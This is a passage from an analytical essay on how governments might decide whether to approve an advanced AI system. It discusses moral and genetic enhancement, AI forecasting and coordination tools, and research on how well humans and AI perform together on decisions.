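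Harris thinks making people more intelligent would largely make them more moral too. He argues that racism, for example, rests on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and that hostility to outsiders can return when conditions get worse, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. The finding that more intelligent people are just as prone to myside bias is a point in their favour.

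Harris's deepest objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's description of humans as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu see no loss of freedom, because morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the best people do now. They have imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say it would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, disagrees, because people could be unfree under such a machine even if it never interfered with them. He expects that anyone with the technology to shape behaviour is much more likely to use it for ill than for good.

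Moral enhancement also has a circularity problem, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) points out. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, deficient people will design the programme meant to fix them. Ministers who choose enhanced researchers for their altruism have a milder version of the same problem and might well favour candidates who share the government's opinions.

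### The children's interests

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a child's lack of consent matters more when parents select a genome than in ordinary reproduction, because selection is in some ways riskier. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that children can later come to terms with their upbringing in a way they can't with genes their parents chose. *Genomic emancipation* answers that parents must eventually tell their children what they chose. If the children say that a choice harmed them, society should probably restrict that choice for the next generation.

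That feedback would take about 20 years, and some choices might prevent it. A reader of the essay imagined a girl called Sally, whose very conservative parents select her for conformity and social anxiety. She might never complain because of the traits they chose. Benson-Tilsen would prohibit choices that severely silence a child, and thinks most clinics would refuse to sell obedience, which nobody knows how to produce. The reader wanted to ban research into how to produce it, seeing no reason to take the risk.

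Raising children to be alignment researchers would also mean choosing their career before they were born. The nearest real case is the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that the millionaire inventor Robert Graham founded to produce "super-kids" from white high achievers, as Smithsonian magazine's *The “Nobel Prize Sperm Bank” Was Racist* describes. More than 240 children came from it. The best known was Doron Blake. When he was six, a tester guessed his IQ at about 180. In Slate's *The Nobel Sperm Bank Celebrity*, Blake, by then 18, said that he had felt a lot of pressure not to let people down, and "I don't think you can breed for good people." He had given up maths and science for music and religion, and hoped to teach at his old school.

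This is one unusual childhood, and his mother had let television crews film him since he was a baby, so the publicity may have done more harm than the expectations. But it's a good reason not to assume that an enhanced child will want the work. The journalist David Plotz tracked down many of the other children. IFLScience's *What happened to the children of the Nobel sperm bank* quotes him describing a bell curve slightly to the right of average, with some brilliant children and some quite mediocre ones.

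Strong selection could also harm the children physically. Benson-Tilsen mentions Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. A hormonal abnormality caused his growth, but his case suggests that the body copes badly with a trait far outside its usual range. Strong selection for intelligence might similarly produce a brain that outgrows its blood supply, though nobody knows how likely this is. And if most parents used the same score, their children might all have a similar kind of intelligence. A team of them could then all miss a mistake that someone who thought differently would have caught.

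Stronger methods of enhancement would create more inequality. Suppose a tenth of families, otherwise average, raise their children's IQs by 7 points. Those families would produce about 30% of the people with an IQ above 145. With a gain of 35 points, they would produce about 95%, and so nearly everyone capable of the hardest technical work. The same could happen between countries. A reader of *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen's case for letting parents rather than the state make genomic choices for their children, feared a world in which both rich and poor countries saw the rich countries' children as superior.

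Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to make the technology widely available. But *Genomic emancipation* concedes that no matter how wide the access, enhanced and unenhanced people might come to stigmatise and eventually attack each other. It also concedes that waiting would be better if such a conflict looked likely and extreme enough.

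## What AI advisers would do, and the case for building them

Ministers who can't wait 20 years for enhanced researchers could turn to AI advisers, which people can build and improve now. The fullest proposals are *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Both begin with the ways decisions go wrong. People may misjudge the facts or the consequences. They may also understand the situation but fail to cooperate, or get what they wanted and later realise that they had neglected something morally important.

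### Tools against ignorance

Some advisers would check what people are told. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes software that would trace a claim to its origin, flag sentences that misrepresent the work they cite, and show how often a speaker's past statements on a topic proved correct. Ministers reading the company's safety case could use such software to find the test behind each assurance and see whether the test supports it.

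Other advisers would make forecasts. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, describes a forecasting system that turns a vague question into several precise ones. For each, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent information and estimates a probability. It then explains how the precise questions differ from what the user meant to ask.

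A related tool would run hundreds of scenarios, with language models simulating the main actors and another model, the "game master", determining the results of their choices. Ministers could see which early choices changed the outcome most. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game master would distort every run. Forethought therefore expects this tool to improve less predictably than forecasting.

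### From a question to a recommendation

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He first had to make the question precise, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. A donor deciding whether to fund the project could use the system in the same way.

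Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. Under the project's own plan, products were at least five to seven years away, which left little time for trials and approval. Many people might not bother with regular nasal sprays against a mild illness. Since the United States does not routinely count colds, progress might also be hard to demonstrate. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the reading of the question.

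The donor still needs a recommendation, which depends on how much the project would change the probability. Suppose the project costs $500 million, and the adviser puts the chance of success at 7% with it and 5% without it. Funding the project is then worthwhile if halving colds is worth more than $25 billion to the donor. If the donor values it at $100 billion, the adviser should recommend funding. But if the chance without the project is 6.8%, the threshold rises to $250 billion, and the adviser should recommend against it.

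So the recommendation depends on a small difference between two forecasts, and AI is less proven at estimating such differences than at ordinary forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

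Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If donors mostly fund projects when the science is already going well, funding will predict success without causing much of it. One remedy is to hold the background conditions fixed and vary only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI system could cover them with fairly little compute. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

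### How good the forecasts are

The best evidence on ordinary questions comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that compares a team of top AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of its best humans. Both teams answer the same questions before anybody knows the outcomes. The table gives the scores from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), where zero is a tie and a negative score means the humans did better.

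| Season | Bot team's score per question | Was the human lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The bots could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the professionals, but the large human lead of 2025 has gone. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Which bots a ministry consults also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

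The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its method for comparing forecasts from different dates becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus avoids this problem by having humans forecast each season.

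About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price. None had reliably beaten it, including the best AI system and the superforecasters. Somebody who copied the price would have been hard to beat on these questions, so parity between humans and AI on them doesn't show much about the judgement of either.

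Before 2026, many claims that AI matched human forecasters rested on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, casts doubt on those claims because a model may have learned the answers in training or found them in a search. The newer evidence is harder to dismiss. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament.

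The best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people on the usual tournament questions, and far faster and cheaper, but they may not get much more accurate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander expects the next two years to settle this.

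Hard decisions are mostly unlike tournament questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. AI progress, which matters most for the successor application, has also been unusually hard to forecast. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. One such surprise would prove little, but Alexander says that AI progress is underestimated every year.

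This makes it hard to know when to ignore a forecast. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander's movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. He admitted that this looked bad, since he was complaining in the same essay that other people would not trust AI forecasters enough. Ministers could say the same, perhaps correctly, about any unwelcome forecast of what the successor system will do.

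### Tools against failed cooperation

Governments can agree about the facts and still fail to do what would suit them all. Suppose the ministers would refuse the successor application for three years if a rival country also refused such applications, and the rival's government would do the same. Each may hide its willingness to refuse, hoping to get something in return. Even if they reach a deal, neither can easily check that the other is keeping it.

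Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes tools for both problems. In the negotiation, each government would have an AI delegate that learns its preferences and consults the ministers when something important is unclear. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which would hear both sides' private positions and propose deals that both should like without revealing what either told it. Even so, impossibility theorems imply that a party can sometimes gain by misrepresenting its position, unless the mediator gives up many good deals.

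To check compliance, the two governments would jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether any data centre is training a successor system. The auditor would examine one country's confidential records, ask for anything that seemed to be missing and report its conclusions to both governments, including any doubts about whether it had full access. The operators would then delete the records. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspection that would work this way in Forethought's interview *AI for civilizational sanity*. A human inspector might remember military secrets and pass them on, but an AI inspector could in theory retain nothing.

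Forethought calls this kind of controlled sharing "structured transparency", and it could work within a country too. An oversight body could compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report only the mismatches. Forethought's example is Britain's Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The same method might help with material like what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, since critics could put questions to an auditor that had read it.

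The versions governments most need are also the hardest to build. A country that wanted to cheat could give the auditor false records, perhaps written by AI. Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist today, and suggests starting with matters as small as the office thermostat. That experience would improve the software, but developers would learn little from it about how the software copes with a hostile intelligence agency.

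### Tools against neglected values

Forethought and 80,000 Hours group aids to moral reasoning with tools for reducing ignorance, which suggests that moral mistakes are a kind of factual mistake. Philosophers have thought more carefully about what such an aid should do, and two of their designs differ on whether it should reach a conclusion.

Savulescu, whose proposal for compulsory moral enhancement raised worries about freedom, has also suggested a milder aid. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), which he wrote with Alberto Giubilini, describes software that applies the user's moral principles to a situation and recommends what to do. They model the software on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, is impartial and never contradicts himself. The software would be designed to have these qualities, but its values would come from the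 user, who could also reject its advice.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that this leaves the user with too little to do. Once people have entered their principles, they need not understand how the verdict follows from them or ask whether the principles are any good. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020) proposes a system that questions the user instead. It would supply facts, ask what the user means by a word, and point out contradictions and faulty logic, but leave the conclusion to the user. Forethought's "reflection scaffolding", an AI coach for tricky situations, is a similar idea.

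Suppose a minister believes that no government should accept more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, and the best estimate of the risk from the successor system is one in fifty. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would tell her to refuse the system. Lara and Deckers's assistant might ask where her one-in-a-thousand limit came from, and whether she would keep to it if thousands of patients would die waiting for a cure as a result. She might still refuse, but she would understand her reasons better.

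The first design seems better for routine choices because it is quick and catches inconsistencies that people miss, but the second looks safer for hard decisions. A minister who has never thought about risks on this scale may have no settled principle to enter, and a ready verdict makes it easy to sign without thinking. But the assistant would take more of her time, and its choice of questions could also steer her.

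Neither design resolves a dispute between people. If 20 ministers enter 20 sets of principles, they may get 20 well-reasoned verdicts that conflict. They would then need something like Forethought's "fast facilitation", in which an AI system interviews each member of a group privately, maps where they disagree and redrafts a proposal until most of them can accept it. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that did a version of it.

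### Why start now

The argument for putting special effort into these tools has three premises:

1. Many bad decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, not malice.
2. AI tools can correct those failures.
3. Having the tools even a few months earlier could matter a great deal.

To support the first premise, 80,000 Hours points to the ineffective response to early warnings about COVID-19 and to wars that every side later regretted. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often choose war over a less destructive settlement because they can't share information or make promises that others believe. Mediators and auditors are meant to solve these problems.

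Another of its examples, governments ignoring climate scientists for decades, fits less well. Those governments had the scientists' warnings, but many people had money or votes to lose by acting on them. Better information may not move such people, even if they aren't malicious. Alexander makes a similar point against the second premise. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, so he asks why adding an AI expert would change their minds. The second premise is therefore more plausible for people who want to decide well but lack time or knowledge, as the ministers presumably do.

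The third premise is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. If a treaty on AI needs automated verification, the verification tool has to be ready before somebody builds the dangerous system. Suppose that system is equally likely to be built in any month of the next five years, and the tool would be ready in month 30. Getting the tool ready in month 21 helps only if the system is built in the nine months between, which has a 15% chance. That is a large benefit for a modest head start, if the tool would prevent the disaster.

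In forecasting, purpose-built software can realistically put a language model about nine months ahead of the model alone. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with such software scored 5 to 11 points better than the same model without it. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the software was worth around nine months of progress. By November, Alexander put the lead at about six months.

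But AI tools help only once people use them. The mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived almost a year into the pandemic. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. If a foreign ministry takes three years to trust an auditor, starting trials early may matter more than finishing the software nine months sooner. Forethought recommends speeding up both development and adoption, including by collecting specialised training data, writing tests for negotiation software and preparing institutions to use it.

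The two organisations disagree about how many people should work on this. 80,000 Hours would like a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to try, because nobody is sure which projects will help and some could do harm. Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on it, and that more than half might do so later.

### Objections

80,000 Hours answers the objection that companies will build the tools anyway by arguing that even a small speed-up could be valuable and that markets neglect some tools. It expects companies to build forecasters for financial trading, for example, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things. Events since September 2025 count against that example, because a forecaster built for one subject seems to be useful for many. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million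 on a prediction market in seven months, and the firms pursuing such profits now sell systems that will forecast the future of the common cold for $8.

The reply is much stronger for treaty verification. Verification needs a large investment before it works, it has few buyers, and most of its benefits go to people who will never pay for it. A philanthropist or government would probably add more by investing in verification than by starting another forecasting company.

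Critics also worry that work on these tools would speed up the development of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours answers that any extra excitement or investment would be tiny compared with the billions already going into AI, and that developers can choose safer projects. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a negotiation tool is peripheral to AI progress and might slow it slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work.

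That seems right for negotiation and fact-checking. It is less reassuring about forecasting, because an AI system that predicts the consequences of actions well can also plan well, and 80,000 Hours itself links planning ability to the danger of AI disempowering people. Forethought also wants to automate alignment research, and accepts that automating one field of research may help to automate others. 80,000 Hours finally replies that the benefits could justify some acceleration, but somebody would have to weigh the benefits against the acceleration for each tool. Both organisations note that people can speed up a useful tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing AI down usually requires a consensus. This makes the work easier to start, but having a tool earlier doesn't replace a slowdown if the ministers need one.

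The most serious objection is that AI advisers would help people with bad aims. A company could use better forecasts to outmanoeuvre its customers, and a politician could use them to plan a power grab. 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon, so tools that improve everyone's understanding should prevent more harm than they cause. It also wants many people and institutions to have these tools, so that no group gains a dangerous advantage.

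This reply works fairly well for fact-checkers and forecasts, because if everyone can see what a policy is likely to do, its backers will find it harder to mislead people. But equal access may not last. Forethought warns that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users will have the best forecasts.

The reply is weak for tools that help people cooperate in secret. Conspirators often fail because they can't find each other safely or trust each other's promises, and a confidential matchmaker and auditor would solve both problems. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses. Executives who fix prices want ordinary profits, so the fact that few people are malicious offers little protection. Giving everybody the same tool wouldn't help much either, because a small group with a clear shared interest can organise more easily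 than the millions it would exploit. Tools that make threats credible could also let a single malicious user extort everyone else by committing to carry out a threat automatically.

Forethought still expects some of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because somebody will build them anyway and a careful developer could build them better. It sees little potential for misuse in open facilitation, or in software that helps everyone spot loopholes in a constitution, if access is wide. Confidential tools could help governments verify a treaty, but their secrecy would also let companies verify a cartel agreement. Developers would have to control who may use these tools and for what, which would also give the developers a good deal of power.

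## Whether people decide better with AI advice

A ministry with a good AI adviser will make better decisions only if its ministers can tell when to follow the advice and when to overrule it. Researchers hope for complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a high standard, because a pair can easily do better than the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone, in which case the human's involvement reduces accuracy. There may still be reasons to keep the human involved, such as having somebody to hold responsible.

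### The override calculation

Suppose an official answers many yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI. The AI is right 90% of the time and the official 70%, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer in 63% of cases (0.9 × 0.7) and on the wrong one in 3%. Only the AI is right in 27% of cases, and only the official in 7%. The pair's accuracy depends on whose answer the official chooses in the 34% of cases where they disagree.

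If she overrides the AI in a random 30% of their disagreements, the pair is right in 63% + 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 7% = 84% of cases. That is 14 percentage points better than she would do alone and 6 points worse than the AI would do alone.

To beat the AI, she has to gain more by overriding wrong advice than she loses by overriding right advice. Let a be the share of right advice that she overrides when she disagrees with it, and b the share of wrong advice. The pair beats the AI if

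0.07b > 0.27a,

so she must override wrong advice about 3.9 times as often as right advice. If she overrides 10% of the right advice she disagrees with, she has to catch at least 39% of the wrong advice. With perfect judgement about when to override, the pair would be right 97% of the time.

In general, the ratio she needs is the AI's odds of being right divided by her own, which here is (90/10) ÷ (70/30), or about 3.9. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the ratio rises to about 42. Even if she caught every error she could, she would then do better than the AI alone only if she overrode less than about 2% of the right advice she disagreed with. So complementarity gets harder to achieve as AI improves, unless people also get better at recognising its mistakes. It is easier to achieve when the AI tends to fail on questions that people find easy than when both fail on the same ones.

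### Teams in the laboratory and in chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before capable chatbots. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

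The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, for example, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

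Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed list of answers. When creating something, such as text or an image, they did slightly better than either partner alone, though there were too few of these results to rule out chance. This is mildly encouraging for ministers, since part of their job is to think of new options, such as approving one generation of successors at a time. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, the human received the AI's input and made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did what it was better at.

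In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs, because they were very good at getting their computers to examine the right positions.

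As Gwern describes, the advantage did not last. Programs now play so well that a person who overrides one mid-game will usually make the move worse. In terms of the calculation, the AI's odds of being right rose much faster than any player's ability to spot its mistakes.

### Doctors with AI, and doctors against it

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system and generalist doctors started with a few facts about each patient and had to ask for more details or tests. Another AI system answered their requests from the original records. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 emergency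 department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

The study compared doctors with MAI-DxO but did not have them work together. If their errors were independent, the override calculation implies that a doctor could improve on the system in the journal cases only by overriding its wrong diagnoses nearly nine times as often as its right ones, counting only cases where one of them had the right answer. For the emergency cases, the ratio would be about 4.6. The emergency cases are probably the fairer test, because a generalist would normally refer the journal's rare puzzles to a specialist.

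Another comparison came in April from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases. The researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to hospital admission.

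Trials in which doctors use AI have more mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them consult GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it had access to much better answers and mostly failed to use them. In a second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients whose diagnosis was already clear. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

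Those trials used written cases and a model that is now old. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI system in mammogram screening of about 106,000 women. The software rated each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In results published in 2025, this method found 29% more cancers than the usual practice of two radiologists reading every scan, with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that AI can help doctors in real clinics, but the trial cannot show complementarity because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

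### Why advice can make decisions worse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer without checking it enough. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives a first-hand account of how it affected 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses in an experiment. Each participant reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

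The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy, so the two should have worked well together. But nurses who saw a misleading prediction got those easy cases wrong as well. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses saw the patient, not that the nurses were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. An average over all cases could hide this danger, and it is a poor guide when a single error may be irreversible.

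People also often reject AI advice that is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When the AI was right and a person initially disagreed, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the person kept the right answer in 80% of cases.

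These people overrode 66% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. To beat the AI, they needed to be about 1.6 times as likely, because only the AI was right in 21% of cases and only the human in 13%. An official who overrode advice at the same rates, with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, would be right in about 78% of cases.

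Overconfidence seems to explain much of this stubbornness, at least among amateurs. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each one was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could also search the web.

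People advised by the AI were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying it. When the AI gave even odds, people were right about 62% of the time, so they clearly knew or found out things that its estimate did not reflect. But whenever the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave even odds. This drop in effort reduced accuracy only modestly.

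Participants were overconfident, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's estimates would raise it by only 0.1. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own evidence reasonably well but gave too little weight to the AI's. Perhaps professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Ministers are experienced politicians but mostly amateurs in AI design, so they could both overrate themselves and distrust advice.

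### Counting the same evidence twice

Accurate advice can also mislead people who trust it about as much as they should. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, raises a patient's chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no evidence and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who then treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

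This error is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its consequences. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of the new information minus the harm from using it badly, and overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

For example, suppose an official estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally reliable pieces of evidence. An AI averages four pieces, three of which she already has. If she treats the two estimates as independent and weights them 10 to 4, she counts three pieces twice, and her expected squared error is 2% higher than it would be without the advice. If she had added only the one new piece to her ten, her error would have fallen by 9%. Now suppose the AI has twelve pieces, nine of which she already has. The overlap is still 75% and she makes the same mistake,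 but the three new pieces reduce her error more than the double counting increases it. Her error falls by 17%, which makes it very slightly lower than the AI's error alone.

More generally, Amin and colleagues find that the effect of advice depends on the amount of overlap. With little overlap, advice helps from the start. With a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI does harm and advice from a stronger one helps. With a lot of overlap, a person with AI advice is never the best decision-maker, and the best choice changes directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In every case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using its advice. The model assumes that people misjudge overlap in one particular way, so it does not show that real people are bound to fall behind. It does suggest that teaching people to use advice could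 be as valuable as improving the adviser.

Overlap is likely to be high for the successor application. If the ministry's experts and its AI adviser both think the system is safe after studying the company's test results, the ministers still have only one set of test results. A second AI adviser that agreed would add little if it had learned from much the same text and read the same file. Somebody would have to run new tests to get independent evidence.

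### Better ways to give advice

One remedy is to stop asking people to weigh advice on every case. Agarwal and colleagues tested several arrangements in a second experiment with new participants. The table also includes the accuracy of GPT-4o alone.

| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
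| People decide and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides where it is confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides where it is confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped because people added most where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's estimates on those cases made almost no further difference. The researchers then calculated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if people responded to it as they had to GPT-4o. With web access, the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for people who saw all its estimates and made every decision. The best division, with people deciding about 14% of the statements, would be right 86.7% of the time.

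This arrangement has a weakness for hard decisions. The researchers could use thousands of statements to check how often the AI was right at each level of confidence, but a government has no such record for successor systems. It might also need a human most when the AI is confident and wrong.

If people have to make every decision, less detailed advice sometimes works better. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or reject applications. Specialists who learned only whether an AI score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score. A specialist who would wrongly reject an applicant scoring 55% might approve the same applicant if told only that the score is above 50%, because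 most applicants above 50% are safer than one scoring 55%.

These specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so an AI deciding alone would have done even better. In the fact-checking experiment, rough estimates worked about as well as exact ones. Rough advice also gives more power to whoever sets the threshold. A threshold of fifty per cent is sensible when wrongly approving a loan and wrongly rejecting one cost the same. For the successor application, a minister might refuse at a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe or accept one in fifty. A warning light set at either level would make that choice for the minister and conceal it.

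Another approach is to alert people to decisions that need careful thought, without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play full games with help from an AI. In some games it gave them the best move at critical moments, and in others it only told them that the moment was critical. Both kinds of help were better than none, and the recommended move helped more at that moment. But players who received it then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who received only an alert thought harder and also played better afterwards. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the alert alone, while weaker players got less.

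An adviser could similarly point ministers to the paragraph of a safety case that the rest depends on. This would suit a series of decisions, such as approving one generation at a time, because the ministers would have to understand the next application too. It would work less well if the ministers were rushed or lacked the expertise to examine the paragraph. The adviser must also know which paragraph matters, which is much easier to establish for a chess program.

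Explaining the AI's advice seems to help less than people often expect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed. Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not improve the accuracy of expert dermatologists who were already receiving AI advice.

Berger and colleagues propose having a human and an AI answer without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. The researchers used answers people had given without AI to calculate how well this would have worked. The method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed a second human in 22–49% of cases.

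The table applies the rules to the official who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 90% of the time. The second human is also right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| What happens when they disagree | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
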